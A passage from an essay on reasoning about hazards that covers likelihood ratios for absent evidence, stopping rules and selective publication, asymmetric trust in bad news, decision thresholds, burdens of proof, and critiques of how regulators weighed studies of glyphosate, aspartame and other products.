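| Drank from the batch and vomited | 10 | 55 | 5.5 |
| Drank from it, did not vomit | 90 | 45 | 0.5 |
| Did not drink from it, vomited | 90 | 45 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 810 | 855 | 1.06 |

Finding a sick infant who drank from the batch multiplies the odds of a correlation by 5.5. Finding a healthy infant who did not drink from it barely changes the odds, because such infants are common whether or not there is a correlation. About 32 of them provide as much evidence as one sick infant who drank from it.

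McKenzie and Mikkelsen prove that seeing both events occur is more informative than seeing neither occur whenever their probabilities add up to less than 1, and less informative whenever they add up to more than 1. This holds regardless of the sizes of the two correlations being compared. For example, suppose a factory seals 90% of its jars properly and 90% of its jars stay fresh. The ratio is 5.5 for an improperly sealed jar that spoiled and 1.06 for a properly sealed jar that stayed fresh.

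McKenzie and Mikkelsen think that presence is nearly always rare in ordinary life because of how people use words. Most people are not accountants and most things are not red, and when a category has a name but its opposite is just "not" that category, the opposite is usually larger. This is an empirical claim, which they offer as plausible without having counted categories, though an earlier experiment by McKenzie and others found that people tend to phrase hypotheses in terms of rare events. Many hazards fit the pattern. Contaminated batches and poisoned infants, for example, are unusual cases that people have reason to name.

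This justifies giving less weight to each joint absence, but not ignoring joint absences. In a sample of 1,000 infants that matched the correlated column exactly, the 55 joint presences would double the odds of a correlation about 135 times. The 855 joint absences would double the odds another 67 times, providing about half as much evidence as the joint presences. An investigator who interviewed only the families of sick infants would miss all the evidence from joint absences.

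### Arguments from ignorance

Logic textbooks since John Locke have listed the "argument from ignorance" as a fallacy. A standard example is "ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't". Scientists often make arguments with much the same structure, such as "this drug is safe, because no one has found any side effects". In *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, Oaksford and Hahn (2004) concluded that the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound. Hahn and Oaksford (2006) attributed the problem to the content of those examples rather than their form.

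On their account, an argument is strong to the extent that its evidence makes its conclusion probable. That depends on the prior and on how well the evidence separates the conclusion from its alternatives. "The drug is toxic because we observed a toxic effect" is as strong as Pr(toxic | positive), and "the drug is not toxic because we observed none" is as strong as Pr(not toxic | negative). Hahn and colleagues show that, with h for the prior probability of toxicity, the positive argument is stronger when

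h² × s(1 − s) > (1 − h)² × c(1 − c)

If h is 0.5, this reduces to the condition derived above, that specificity exceeds sensitivity. At other priors the two conditions can disagree, because this one compares how confident we are after each finding, while the earlier one compares how much each finding changes our confidence. In the toxin example from the first section, where the prior was 10%, a positive finding left a 77% probability that the toxin was present, while a negative one left a 96% probability that it was absent. The conclusion that the batch was clean was better supported, even though the negative finding was much weaker evidence, because we were already 90% confident of it before the test. The conclusion that the toxin was present would be better supported only if the prior were above about 22%.

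A company and its critic can easily misunderstand each other here. The company may be right that its product is almost certainly safe after a clean test, and the critic may also be right that the test added little to that certainty.

The example about ghosts is also odd because a lack of evidence against something is supposed to show that it exists. Senator Joseph McCarthy reportedly named someone as a communist on the grounds that there was "nothing in the files to disprove his Communist connections". Brown and Key (2019), in *You look but do not find*, use the remark to show where slogans about absent evidence can lead. But such arguments are sometimes good. Hahn and colleagues imagine asking the organiser of a staff picnic whether Smith is coming, and hearing that "Smith hasn't said that he's not coming". This is no reason to expect him if nobody has replied yet, but if everybody has replied,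 he is coming.

For the cases in between, suppose people who are not coming say so with probability r, and people who are coming never say that they are not. The lack of a refusal then multiplies the odds that Smith is coming by 1 ÷ (1 − r), which is 1 if r is zero, 2 if r is 0.5 and 10 if r is 0.9. Philosophers call a record epistemically closed if anything true and relevant would be in it. A railway timetable comes close, so if it does not list a station, the train does not stop there. McCarthy's files were presumably very far from closed, since few people have a document in a government file proving that they have no communist connections.

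The argument by Stephens in the first section requires a searcher who is uncertain and takes everything relevant into account. It also requires what he calls genuine evidence, meaning that the sign must be more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. For a test, this is the same as s + c > 1, so any informative test meets the second requirement. A sign fails it if people have misunderstood the sign and it actually points the other way. Stephens adds that even if a failed search counts against a hypothesis, other evidence may still make the hypothesis worth believing. His argument does not establish which finding produces the larger shift, but the condition c > s does.

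The philosopher Elliott Sober uses fossils as his main example in *Absence of evidence and evidence of absence* (2009). Suppose that an intermediate form between two species certainly existed if they share an ancestor, and had a 50% chance of existing if they do not. Suppose also that fossil hunters have a 1% chance of finding any form that existed. Finding the intermediate would then double the odds of common ancestry (0.01 ÷ 0.005). Not finding it would multiply the odds by 0.99 ÷ 0.995, lowering them by about 0.5%. A gap in the fossil record is therefore evidence against common ancestry, but such weak evidence that a biologist can reasonably ignore it.

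Sober notes that he defines strength by the likelihood ratio, and that other measures would require other definitions. The condition c > s also depends on using the likelihood ratio. If we measured the shift in belief in percentage points, the negative finding could move belief further even when specificity was higher, as it did in the first section when the prior was 90%.

Matthew Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects to accounts on which missing evidence counts when people strongly expected to find it. Scientists who study the distant past seldom have such expectations, yet they appeal to missing evidence anyway. Brewer thinks they are right to do so because it gives them a framework for investigating related hypotheses, such as whether the traces could have survived. This is a real use of missing evidence, but it is compatible with the Bayesian account.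 On that account, the absence of a sign is evidence against a hypothesis if the sign is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. If the sign is improbable either way, its absence is weak evidence. Geologists can therefore treat a missing trace as a reason to investigate further and still change their minds very little.

### Looking everywhere

One can of contaminated formula proves that a company has sold some, but proving that it never has would require testing every can. Whenever there are more places to look than anyone can search, the same difference exists between proving that something exists and proving that it doesn't.

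Likelihood ratios make this a matter of degree. If a person searches 90% of the places where a hazard could equally well be, and would recognise it on sight, the search has a sensitivity of 90%, and finding nothing divides the odds that the hazard is present by 10. Being certain that it is absent requires searching the remaining 10% too. But if there are few places to look, absence is as easy to prove as presence. Brown and Key give the example of somebody who looks for keys on a bookshelf, sees only books and concludes that the keys are not there. The argument from logic also assumes that the one positive instance is beyond doubt, but a laboratory that contaminates its own samples may report a toxin that was never in the can.

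It is often hard to know whether a search covered the right places. Brown and Key accept a failure to find something as evidence of its absence when the method is sound and we could reasonably expect to find something if the hypothesis were true. On this basis they argue that fish do not feel pain, because nobody has found in them the neural circuitry that pain depends on in other vertebrates. Critics reply that some other part of the fish brain may produce pain. This reply is better understood as a claim about the test's sensitivity than as an attempt to shift the burden of proof, which is how Brown and Key regard it. The missing circuitry is strong evidence against pain in fish if pain requires it, but much weaker evidence if different circuitry can also produce pain, because fish could then lack the familiar kind whether or not they feel pain. No general rule about absent evidence will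 resolve the dispute, because it is about how pain works.

Some searches cannot succeed even if their target exists. Bertrand Russell imagined a china teapot orbiting the sun, too small for anyone on Earth to detect. *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* (Young, Madsen and Yousefi, 2023) explains that we will lack evidence of the teapot whether or not it exists, so the lack of evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1. The teapot is still very improbable, but only because it was improbable to begin with.

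Ecologists often compile tables of which species are present at which sites. MacKenzie, Bailey and Nichols warn that a species that is present but undetected enters such a table as a "false absence". As with the counts of confirmed cereulide cases, readers cannot tell from a zero in the table how thoroughly anyone searched.

### When the searcher stops and what gets published

A search for a hazard ends naturally if it succeeds. Otherwise, somebody has to decide when to stop, and readers need to know how they decided. Consider a company whose test has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%. It tests a product up to three times, stops as soon as it gets a clean result and publishes only that result. If the tests err independently, a hazardous product will produce at least one clean result 49% of the time, and a safe product will almost always do so. The published result therefore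 divides the odds of the hazard by about 2, whereas a clean result from a single planned test would divide them by 4.75.

If the company got two positive findings before the clean one it published, the three together multiply the odds by 16 × 16 ÷ 4.75, or about 54. Knowing all three results would make a reader much more worried, even though the published one alone would be slightly reassuring. A reader with the full record would not need to know why the company stopped testing, because the likelihood ratio already reflects everything the tests found.

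Stopping rules can weaken positive findings too. A campaign group that tests a product up to three times and stops at the first positive will get a positive for 14% of safe products and 99% of hazardous ones. If it announces only the positive, the announcement multiplies the odds of a hazard by 7, rather than the 16 for a positive from a single test.

When nothing is published, what a reader can infer depends on which results would have been published. The table uses the same test and shows how the lack of a publication changes the odds of the hazard under two publishing policies. In the right-hand column, the reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a test took place, whether or not the product is hazardous.

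| The company publishes | Silence, if it certainly tested | Silence, if it may have tested |
|---|---|---|
| Only positive findings | odds ÷ 4.75 | odds ÷ 1.6 |
| Only negative findings | odds × 16 | odds × 1.7 |

If a company that always advertises its clean results has tested a product and announces nothing, its silence is as alarming as a finding of harm. Silence from a journal that prints only discoveries of harm is mildly reassuring, but only to the extent that researchers have looked. Public-health officials often have to describe an absence of findings. Cummings (2015) studies "no evidence" statements in public health, including those about the safety of beef after the outbreak of mad cow disease and the supposed link between the MMR vaccine and autism. "No evidence of harm" could follow from many large studies or from none, so it is reasonable for listeners to discount the phrase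 when they do not know which.

Young and colleagues explain how silence can count against the person who stays silent. In their model, a source who wants the audience to believe something false lies when there is little pressure to be accurate and says nothing when the pressure is strong. Suppose it is illegal to lie in parliament, and a finance minister ignores a question there about whether the government's tax policy worked. The minister would surely have said yes if the policy had worked, so the silence suggests that it did not. The inference is weaker if a journalist asks the question in the street, where the minister could more easily have lied. It is also weaker if the politician is too junior to know the answer, since ignorance would then explain the silence.

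### What people would have to know

None of this shows that people who discount negative findings do so for these reasons. McKenzie and Mikkelsen claim only that people take rarity and their prior beliefs into account in the right direction, and say they do not think people process information in the best possible Bayesian way. When students in one of their experiments judged unfamiliar variables, most preferred whichever observation was labelled "yes" on both variables, even though the experimenters could swap the labels without changing the facts. McKenzie and Mikkelsen see this as a sensible default for people who know nothing else. It would mislead anyone who relied on it when the thing labelled "yes" was common.

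The card experiments by Cherubini and colleagues are harder to explain in this way. Participants were shown all the probabilities, so they had no need to guess what is usually rare, but they still tended to follow the present letters when the absent ones were stronger evidence.

A person who discounts negative findings because tests often miss things should give them weight when a test seldom misses anything. The enzyme test in the first section hardly ever misses the infection, so a patient would be wrong to dismiss a negative result from it by saying that "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence."

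## The case for believing reports of danger more readily than reports of safety

Suppose two equally careful studies of a food additive disagree, with one finding it harmful and the other finding it safe. Many people would trust the first study more. Even if both are equally likely to be wrong, the consequences of being wrong might justify this. Someone who wrongly trusts the second study may be poisoned, while someone who wrongly trusts the first usually just goes without the additive.

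### How people respond to bad news

Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2001), in *Better Negative than Positive?*, report three studies of this preference. In the first, people trusted results that indicated a health risk more than results that indicated little risk, however credible the source was. In the second, the more risk the results indicated, the more confidence people had in them. In the third, people had more confidence in animal tests of a food additive when the tests pointed to harm in humans than when they pointed to safety. (Psychologists call reports of danger "negative" because they are bad news, although a tester would call them positive findings.)

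People's greater trust in bad news may partly reflect good judgement about tests. A large effect is less likely than a small one to be due to chance, and an animal test can miss a harm that occurs only in humans. But people trusted bad news more even when the source was credible, so distrust of particular sources does not fully explain it.

Trust in the people who manage hazards shows a similar pattern. *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (Slovic, 1993) argued that trust is slow to build and that a single mishap can destroy it. Slovic and his colleagues had asked people how each of 45 pieces of good or bad news about the management of a nuclear power plant would change their trust in the managers. *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* (Eiser and White, 2006) reanalysed the answers and found that, on a scale from −7 to +7, bad news lowered trust by an average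 of 4.7 points, while good news raised it by 3.1.

This does not have to be a bias. If a badly run plant has a serious incident on one day in 1,000 and a well-run plant on one in 10,000, an incident raises the odds that a plant is badly run tenfold, while a day without one lowers them by only about 0.09%. It would take about seven years of uneventful days to cancel out one incident. Slovic made a similar point when he asked how many positive events a day of safe operation amounts to.

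If this explanation is right, the difference should shrink when the good news covers more than a single day. Eiser and White compared news about events, such as an accident, with news about policies, such as careful staff training. In their experiment, which used a scale from −3 to +3, bad events lowered trust by 1.55 points and good events raised it by 0.83. The difference disappeared for policies, with bad ones lowering trust by 1.68 and good ones raising it by 1.69. In Slovic's data, the difference was smaller for policies than for events but did not disappear, with 4.35 points for bad policies and 3.64 for good ones.

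### Prior attitudes

People who already dislike a product may trust bad news about it simply because they expect bad news. White, Pahl and colleagues (2003), in *Trust in Risky Messages*, tested this with food additives. Earlier work had not separated whether a message was alarming or reassuring from whether it reported a definite effect or a null result, so they varied the two independently. The 235 participants still trusted the alarming messages more, but only those who already had negative attitudes distrusted the reassuring ones. In a second study, 252 people read about a vitamin, an additive that most people like. They had more confidence in messages that agreed with their attitudes, and reassuring messages changed their view of the risk more than alarming ones did.

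Eiser and White found the same reversal between industries. Bad news about nuclear power changed trust more than good news did, but when they attributed the same events to the pharmaceutical industry, good news changed it more. *New Information and Social Trust* (Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues, 2002) reported two earlier surveys about nuclear power and the food supply, in which both the type of news and people's initial trust mattered.

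It can be reasonable to trust a study more because it agrees with you. Suppose a reader thinks a study is equally likely to be sound or worthless. A sound study gives the right answer, while a worthless one finds harm or no harm with equal probability. If she is 90% sure that an additive is harmful, she expects a sound study to agree with her 90% of the time and a worthless one 50% of the time. She should then be 64% confident that the study is sound if it finds harm, but only 17% confident if it finds none. A reader with no opinion about the additive should trust the study equally whichever result it reports.

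In *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) asked 396 people in Britain about events connected with genetically modified food. People with clear opinions for or against it interpreted the events to fit those opinions, but bad news affected undecided people more than good news did. Prior attitudes therefore seem to explain much, but not all, of the greater effect of bad news. The rest could be a bias, or the bad events could have been more informative.

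### Bad news that passes from person to person

Most people learn about hazards second-hand. In *Bad News Has Wings*, Jagiello and Hills (2018) had 154 people pass messages along 14 chains, half of them about nuclear energy and half about food additives. The first person in each chain read four articles that balanced the dangers against the benefits and wrote a message for the next person. The next four people each read only the message before theirs and wrote a new one. The chain then split into two branches of three people, and the first person in one branch also read the original articles.

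The share of negative statements grew as messages passed along the chains about nuclear energy, but did not change significantly along the chains about food additives. Across all positions in the chains, 74% of the statements about nuclear energy were negative, compared with 65% of those about food additives. This is weak evidence that negativity grows faster when people dread the topic, because there were only seven chains per topic and the difference between the two trends was not significant.

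In the nuclear chains, people who read the original articles distorted fewer statements (20%, against 61% in the other branch), but their messages were still more negative than those at the start of the chain. With so few messages in each branch, the experiment may have missed a modest effect of the articles on how negative the messages were.

If alarming statements survive retelling better than reassuring ones, a person at the end of the chain will hear mostly bad news even when the original evidence was balanced. This is a reason to give less weight to second-hand reports of danger.

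### The cost of each mistake

The strongest argument for treating reports of danger differently concerns how people should act on them. A false alarm means taking a precaution when there is no hazard, and a miss means not taking one when there is. F is the loss from a false alarm and M is the loss from a miss, each measured against the right decision.

| | Hazard present | Hazard absent |
|---|---|---|
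| Take the precaution | 0 | F |
| Do nothing | M | 0 |

If p is the probability of the hazard, the expected cost of taking the precaution is (1 − p) × F, and the expected cost of doing nothing is p × M. The precaution is worth taking when

p × M > (1 − p) × F

which rearranges to

p > F ÷ (F + M)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. It is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad. If a miss is 99 times worse than a false alarm, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 99), or 1%.

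At that threshold, a parent should throw away a batch of formula from the first section's worked example even after a clean test. If the tests err independently, a second clean test would still leave a 1.8% probability that the batch contained the toxin, and a third clean test would bring the probability below 1%.

If a safer brand has the toxin in only one batch in 1,000, rather than one in ten, the parent can use an untested batch, because the 0.1% probability that it contains the toxin is well below the same threshold. A single positive finding raises that probability to 2.9%, which is above it, so the parent should throw the batch away even though there is a 97% chance that it is fine.

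Page (1983), in *On the Meaning of the Preponderance Test in Judicial Regulation*, applies this reasoning to lawsuits over chemicals. He imagines an anti-nausea drug that may cause birth defects. Its benefits are worth $300 million, and if it is harmful, the harm comes to $1 billion. Wrongly withdrawing it would cost $300 million. Wrongly leaving it on the market would cost $700 million, because patients would still get the benefits. The threshold probability of harm is therefore 300 ÷ (300 + 700), or 30%. Page argues that a court which puts the probability at 45% should hold the company liable, even though the drug is probably harmless, because the verdict affects which drugs companies will sell in future.

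Page also describes 1,000 such cases. The court puts the probability of harm at 10% in 300 of them, 40% in 500 and 80% in 200. If these probabilities are accurate, the expected mistakes under two thresholds are as follows.

| Threshold for liability | Harmless drugs withdrawn | Harmful drugs left on sale | Total cost of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 340 | 30 | $123 billion |
| 50% | 40 | 230 | $173 billion |

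The lower threshold leads to 100 more mistakes, but its mistakes cost $50 billion less in total. Someone who judged the court by how often it was right would wrongly prefer the higher threshold.

### Smoke detectors

The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse calls this reasoning the smoke detector principle. A smoke detector that goes off when somebody burns toast is annoying, but one that never reacted to toast might also miss some fires. Nesse argued that natural selection has set the body's defences, such as vomiting and panic, in much the same way. Vomiting wastes a meal, but keeping down a poison can be fatal, so a healthy body will often vomit when there is no poison. If a system responds whenever the probability of danger is at least 1%, up to 99% of its alarms could be false even when it is working perfectly.

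The psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss extended the idea to human judgement in 2000, calling it error management theory. The theory predicts that if one kind of mistake was regularly worse for our ancestors than the other, people will be biased towards the less serious one. For example, mistaking a stick for a snake wastes only a few seconds, while failing to recognise a real snake can be fatal.

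People also seem to approve of this kind of caution in others. Eiser and White described events at a nuclear plant and asked how each would affect people's trust in its managers. When the managers shut the plant down and warned residents, trust rose even if the cause turned out to be a faulty warning system, and it rose more than after a warning about a real problem. Trust fell furthest when managers missed a real danger and were not open about it. But participants judged only isolated events, and Eiser and White acknowledge that people may not tolerate repeated false alarms.

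False alarms can also persist because, as the report *Public perception of risk* points out, people who avoid something they think is dangerous do not learn whether their fears were justified. A parent who throws away every suspect batch, for example, never finds out how many were safe.

### Acting sooner and believing more

The argument that missing a hazard is worse than raising a false alarm justifies acting on a low probability of danger, but it does not make the danger more probable. The parent in the example can throw the formula away while believing it is almost certainly safe.

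A parent who also raises her estimate of the probability to be careful counts the harm of a miss twice. Suppose she triples the odds of a hazard because the stakes are high, then applies the 1% threshold, which already reflects the stakes. She will act as though a miss were 297 times as bad as a false alarm, when she thinks it is only 99 times as bad.

An exaggerated belief can also distort other decisions, where mistakes have different consequences. If a baby is vomiting and a doctor is too sure that the formula is responsible, she may not look for an infection. Changing the formula is an easy precaution, and she can take it without believing that the formula caused the illness.

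The evolutionary argument does not close this gap. Natural selection acts on what animals do, and an animal will flee at the same moment whether it overestimates the chance of a predator or estimates it correctly and has a low threshold for fleeing. Overestimating may be a useful shortcut when there is no time to think. But someone reading a study of a food additive has time, so error management theory may explain why people believe bad news too readily without showing that they should.

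It is less clear whether this criticism applies to the people in Siegrist and Cvetkovich's studies. Someone who says that he trusts an alarming study may mean that he thinks it is right, or that he is willing to rely on it. Relying on a study partly means acting on it, so the consequences of being wrong could justify relying on it.

### Values and the weighing of evidence

Some philosophers of science doubt that scientists can separate belief from action so neatly. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a contaminant than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk.

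Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists do not need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability, and whoever has to act can compare it with a threshold. Defenders of the argument object that scientists are also uncertain about the probability and have to decide when their estimate is good enough to report. MacGillivray (2019), in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, answers that this second uncertainty can be incorporated into the first.

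For example, suppose a toxicologist thinks there is an 80% chance that the right probability of harm is 0.1% and a 20% chance that it is 10%. The overall probability is 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 10%, or about 2.1%, which is above a threshold of 1%, so precaution is justified. The toxicologist would reach the opposite conclusion by asking whether the right figure was more likely than not to exceed 1%. Page warns that asking this question makes courts too lax when the possible harm is large compared with the benefits.

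Heather Douglas makes a version of the argument that is harder to answer. Before scientists can report a probability, they have to choose models and interpret ambiguous data. In dioxin research, one of her examples, pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Douglas argues that the consequences of a mistake should influence how pathologists classify borderline slides.

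MacGillivray would rather have scientists repeat the analysis with each reasonable choice and show how much the answer changes. Values would then enter openly, when somebody compares the possible actions. One reason is that nobody can judge how bad a mistake would be without knowing what action is being considered. Overestimating the risk of a flood is much worse if it leads a government to resettle a town than if it leads to better evacuation plans. Other people may also reuse a risk assessment for decisions that its authors never imagined. Critics of inductive risk also ask why scientists' moral judgements should count for more than those of the public.

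MacGillivray has the better argument about what scientists should aim for, but he concedes that a full analysis is expensive and can seldom cover every source of uncertainty. When scientists have to make the choices that Douglas describes, as they sometimes will, they should at least record whether each choice raises or lowers the estimated risk. If five successive assumptions each triple the estimate for the sake of caution, the final figure is 243 times too high, and a reader who doesn't know about them cannot correct it. The factors of 100 and 3 that European authorities used to set a safe level of cereulide for infants are easier to defend, because anyone who disagrees with them can remove them.

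### Who benefits from reassurance

Another argument for believing reports of danger more readily is that companies often pay for studies of their own products and gain when the studies find no harm. Huss, Egger and colleagues (2007), in *Source of funding and results of studies of health effects*, reviewed experiments on whether radiation from mobile phones affects the body. The odds of reporting a statistically significant effect were 0.11 times as high for studies funded only by industry as for studies funded by a public agency or charity. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.78, but adjusting for study quality and the number of outcomes reported made little difference.

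Suppose publicly funded studies detect a real effect 80% of the time and give a false alarm 5% of the time, and industry funding multiplies the odds of a positive finding by 0.11 whether or not the effect is real. Industry-funded studies would then detect a real effect about 31% of the time and give a false alarm about 0.6% of the time.

| Who paid | Positive finding | Negative finding |
|---|---|---|
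| Public agency or charity | odds × 16 | odds ÷ 4.75 |
| Industry | odds × 53 | odds ÷ 1.4 |

A reader would be right to give little weight to an industry-funded study that found no harm, and to take one that found harm very seriously. These figures are illustrative and do not come from real studies. The review cannot show which group of studies was closer to the truth, and the publicly funded ones may have reported too many effects.

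This defence supports suspicion of anyone who gains from a study's conclusion, including those who gain from alarm. A campaign group may raise more money after a frightening result, and a competitor may sell more of its own product. The defence also doesn't explain why Siegrist and Cvetkovich's participants believed bad news more readily regardless of the source's credibility. It gives good reason to check who paid for a particular study, but little support for a general rule about good and bad news.

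### Burdens of proof

Courts need a rule for deciding cases when the facts remain uncertain. Kaplow (2012) explains in *Burden of Proof* that the plaintiff in an ordinary American civil case must show that the claim is more likely true than not, a threshold of just over 50%. A prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Judges usually justify the difference by saying that mistakes in either direction are equally bad in civil cases, but that convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one.

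If a wrongful conviction is ten times worse than a wrongful acquittal, the formula gives a threshold for conviction of 10 ÷ (10 + 1), or about a 91% probability of guilt. A guilty defendant may well be dangerous, yet criminal courts require more evidence of guilt than of innocence. Comparing the harm of the two errors therefore does not always favour the report of danger.

Kaplow thinks that the usual justifications are inadequate. High stakes make both wrongful acquittals and wrongful convictions worse, and if both harms double, the threshold stays the same. He points out that a doctor choosing a treatment would compare its benefit to patients who have the disease with its harm to those who don't, rather than rely on a slogan about how many sick people should go untreated to spare one healthy person an operation. In law, the threshold also changes how people behave, which the simple formula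 leaves out. A low threshold deters harmful conduct, but it can also discourage useful conduct, such as treating high-risk patients, because people fear that a court will wrongly blame them.

The precautionary principle shifts the burden of proof. As a glossary in *Health Effects of Mobile Phone Usage* defines it, when people suspect that an action is harmful and scientists do not agree that it is safe, whoever wants to take the action must prove that it is not harmful. This definition does not specify how much evidence is enough. If the probability of harm must be zero, no company can meet the standard with a test that sometimes misses the hazard, because even a long series of negative findings leaves some probability of harm. A usable version of the principle needs a threshold above zero, which must depend on how much harm comes from allowing a dangerous action and how much from blocking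 a safe one.

The Delaney Clause, a US law, declared that no food additive was safe if it caused cancer in people or animals, whatever the dose. MacGillivray explains that this rule became unworkable as better methods revealed far more carcinogens in food than legislators had expected, some much more potent than others. Regulators now mostly consider the level of risk, along with costs and benefits.

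### The victims of precaution

Discussions of inductive risk often describe a false alarm as an expense for industry and a miss as harm to people's health. MacGillivray objects that unnecessary precautions harm the public too. They use money that a government could have spent on other protection, and they can replace one risk with another. In Page's example, withdrawing a harmless drug would leave 10 million women without relief from nausea. MacGillivray does not claim there is too much regulation overall, and he accepts precautionary rules where a miss would be far worse than a false alarm, as with tsunami warnings.

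These harms should be counted in F. The 1% threshold for infant formula depends on parents being able to buy another brand easily. In a severe shortage, throwing a batch away might mean that a baby goes hungry. If a miss were then only four times worse than a false alarm, the threshold would rise to 20% with no change in the evidence about the batch, and a parent should use a batch that had a 10% chance of containing the toxin.

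A cheaper precaution is worth taking at a lower probability of danger. Suppose again that a miss is 99 times worse than needlessly destroying a batch, and that a factory can hold the batch for two weeks at a tenth of the cost of destroying it. Destroying the batch is worthwhile if the probability of danger is above 1%, and holding it if the probability is above about 0.1%. A report too weak to justify destroying the batch may still justify holding it while a laboratory repeats the test.

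## The case that regulators accept evidence of safety too easily

Some critics say regulators are too slow to believe reports of danger, while members of the public may believe them too readily. Van Zwanenberg, Millstone and Livingston Ortolani (2025), in *Asymmetric evaluations of scientific evidence indicating harm*, argue that agencies search for flaws in studies that find harm but readily accept studies that find none.

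The first example is bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease. After it was discovered in British cattle in the mid-1980s, officials adopted the theory that it was a form of scrapie, a sheep disease widely thought to be harmless to people. One of the government's own advisers privately called the theory largely guesswork. It was just as plausible that BSE would behave differently from scrapie, but ministers and officials treated scientists who said so with contempt. The most important measures to protect consumers came nearly three years after the discovery. In March 1996, ministers announced that a new, fatal brain disease had appeared in humans, very probably because people had eaten contaminated food.

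### Four kinds of unequal treatment

The paper examines how regulators assessed a group of fungicides, a genetically modified maize, the sweetener aspartame and the weedkiller glyphosate. It describes four ways the regulators treated evidence of harm less favourably than evidence of safety.

One problem is unequal scrutiny, which means looking for flaws mainly in studies that found harm. In 2016, reviewers at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) summarised 65 studies of whether pure glyphosate damages genes. They gave reasons to give little weight to 19 of the 21 studies that found damage. Their only comment on the 44 that found none was that it was unclear why one had used glyphosate of only 62% purity.

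Regulators can also hold a flaw against one study and overlook it in another. In the late 1990s, ecologists studied maize that produces a bacterial toxin that kills insect pests. They fed caterpillars that had eaten the maize to lacewings, which eat crop pests, and more of the lacewings died than in the control group. EPA and members of an EU scientific committee objected that too many of the control insects had also died. But regulators had relied on some studies that found no harm even though the control insects in those studies had died at higher rates. EPA's own scientific advisory panel complained that the agency had singled out the lacewing work for "an excessively critical analysis".

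In the fungicide case, the criticisms differed in how much support they had. Two studies had found liver tumours in mice that ate ETU, a chemical that forms when the fungicides break down. Britain's Advisory Committee on Pesticides suggested that the tumours came from mechanisms that would not affect people at normal doses. It gave no evidence for this, and US regulators had evidence against it. The committee also suggested that tumours in one of the studies were due to chance, because they are common in mice. But in one strain in that study, 88% of treated males and all treated females had liver tumours, compared with 21% of untreated males and no untreated females.

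The same committee accepted without comment a negative study of one of the fungicides, with only ten rats in each group. If the fungicide had raised the tumour rate from 10% to 60%, the study would have had only a 66% chance of detecting the increase. With a false-positive rate of 5%, a negative finding from such a study reduces the odds of even this large an effect by a factor of only 2.8.

Finally, regulators may accept inconclusive evidence of safety while rejecting inconclusive evidence of harm. British and American advisers pointed out that lacewings eat a more varied diet in a field than in a laboratory, so the deaths did not show that the maize was unsafe. But they had accepted other laboratory studies as evidence that it was safe. In the standard test, researchers coated moth eggs with the toxin, although lacewing larvae pierce eggs and suck out the contents. The larvae may not have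 swallowed any toxin, in which case the lack of harm was not evidence of safety.

### Two counts for aspartame

The aspartame case shows how much these accusations can depend on who does the counting. Millstone and a colleague, Dawson, had earlier examined EFSA's 2013 review of the sweetener. By their count, EFSA's expert panel treated as unreliable 19 of the 81 studies that found no harm and all 73 that found possible harm. Kass and Lodi, replying for EFSA, counted 27 of 78 (35%) and 16 of 37 (43%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

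The main disagreement is over how many studies found harm. Reviewers have to decide, for example, whether heavier livers in one group of rats count as a sign of harm. Millstone and Dawson listed every study and explained how they had classified it. EFSA had not published a similar list by 2025, so outsiders could check only the critics' figures.

The panel's treatment of individual studies also gives the critics some support. It accepted negative studies with only four or five animals per group, but discounted a positive one from the Ramazzini Institute in Bologna that used 1,800 rats instead of the usual 400. The institute let the rats live until they died naturally, which gave cancers longer to develop. The panel thought respiratory disease was more likely than aspartame to have caused the cancers, although infection rates did not differ significantly between treated and untreated rats.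 Van Zwanenberg and colleagues consider the longer experiment more sensitive and more specific. It was plausibly more sensitive, but old rats develop more tumours and infections anyway, so it is less clear that it was more specific.

### The glyphosate count

Germany's BfR assessed glyphosate for the EU. According to the paper, the BfR's 2013 report covered 109 studies of genotoxicity, or damage to genes, which can lead to cancer.

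| Result of the study | Reviewed | Accepted, no limitations noted | Accepted despite limitations | Discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | 60 | 42 | 15 | 3 |
| Harm | 49 | 1 | 0 | 48 |

BfR discounted 5% of the studies that indicated no harm and 98% of those that indicated harm. When it noted limitations in a study that indicated no harm, it usually accepted the result anyway, but it never did so for a study that indicated harm.

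One objection is that BfR might have applied a single strict standard that academic studies tended to fail. Nearly all the positive studies were academic work published in journals, which often does not follow official test guidelines, while companies had commissioned most of the negative studies to satisfy regulators. Van Zwanenberg and colleagues answer that 16 of the peer-reviewed studies found no harm, and BfR accepted all of them. Their figures can be rearranged to show this.

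| Share that BfR discounted | Found no harm | Found harm |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioned by companies | 3 of 44 | 0 of 1 |
| Published in journals | 0 of 16 | 48 of 48 |

BfR clearly did not reject studies just because they were academic. But a reviewer who applied the same standards to every study could still discount more positive findings than negative ones, because some flaws cast doubt on only one kind of result. A dose high enough to poison cells may damage their genes indirectly, which makes a positive finding ambiguous but a negative one more convincing. A dose that is too low has the opposite effect, and BfR discounted the three negative studies for this reason.

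That could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. BfR also discounted positive studies because of poor reporting or departures from guidelines, and these flaws can occur whatever a study finds. It would be surprising if they had spoiled so many of the 48 positive studies and none of the 16 negative ones. A better test would be to remove the results from all 64 papers and ask new reviewers to judge the methods.

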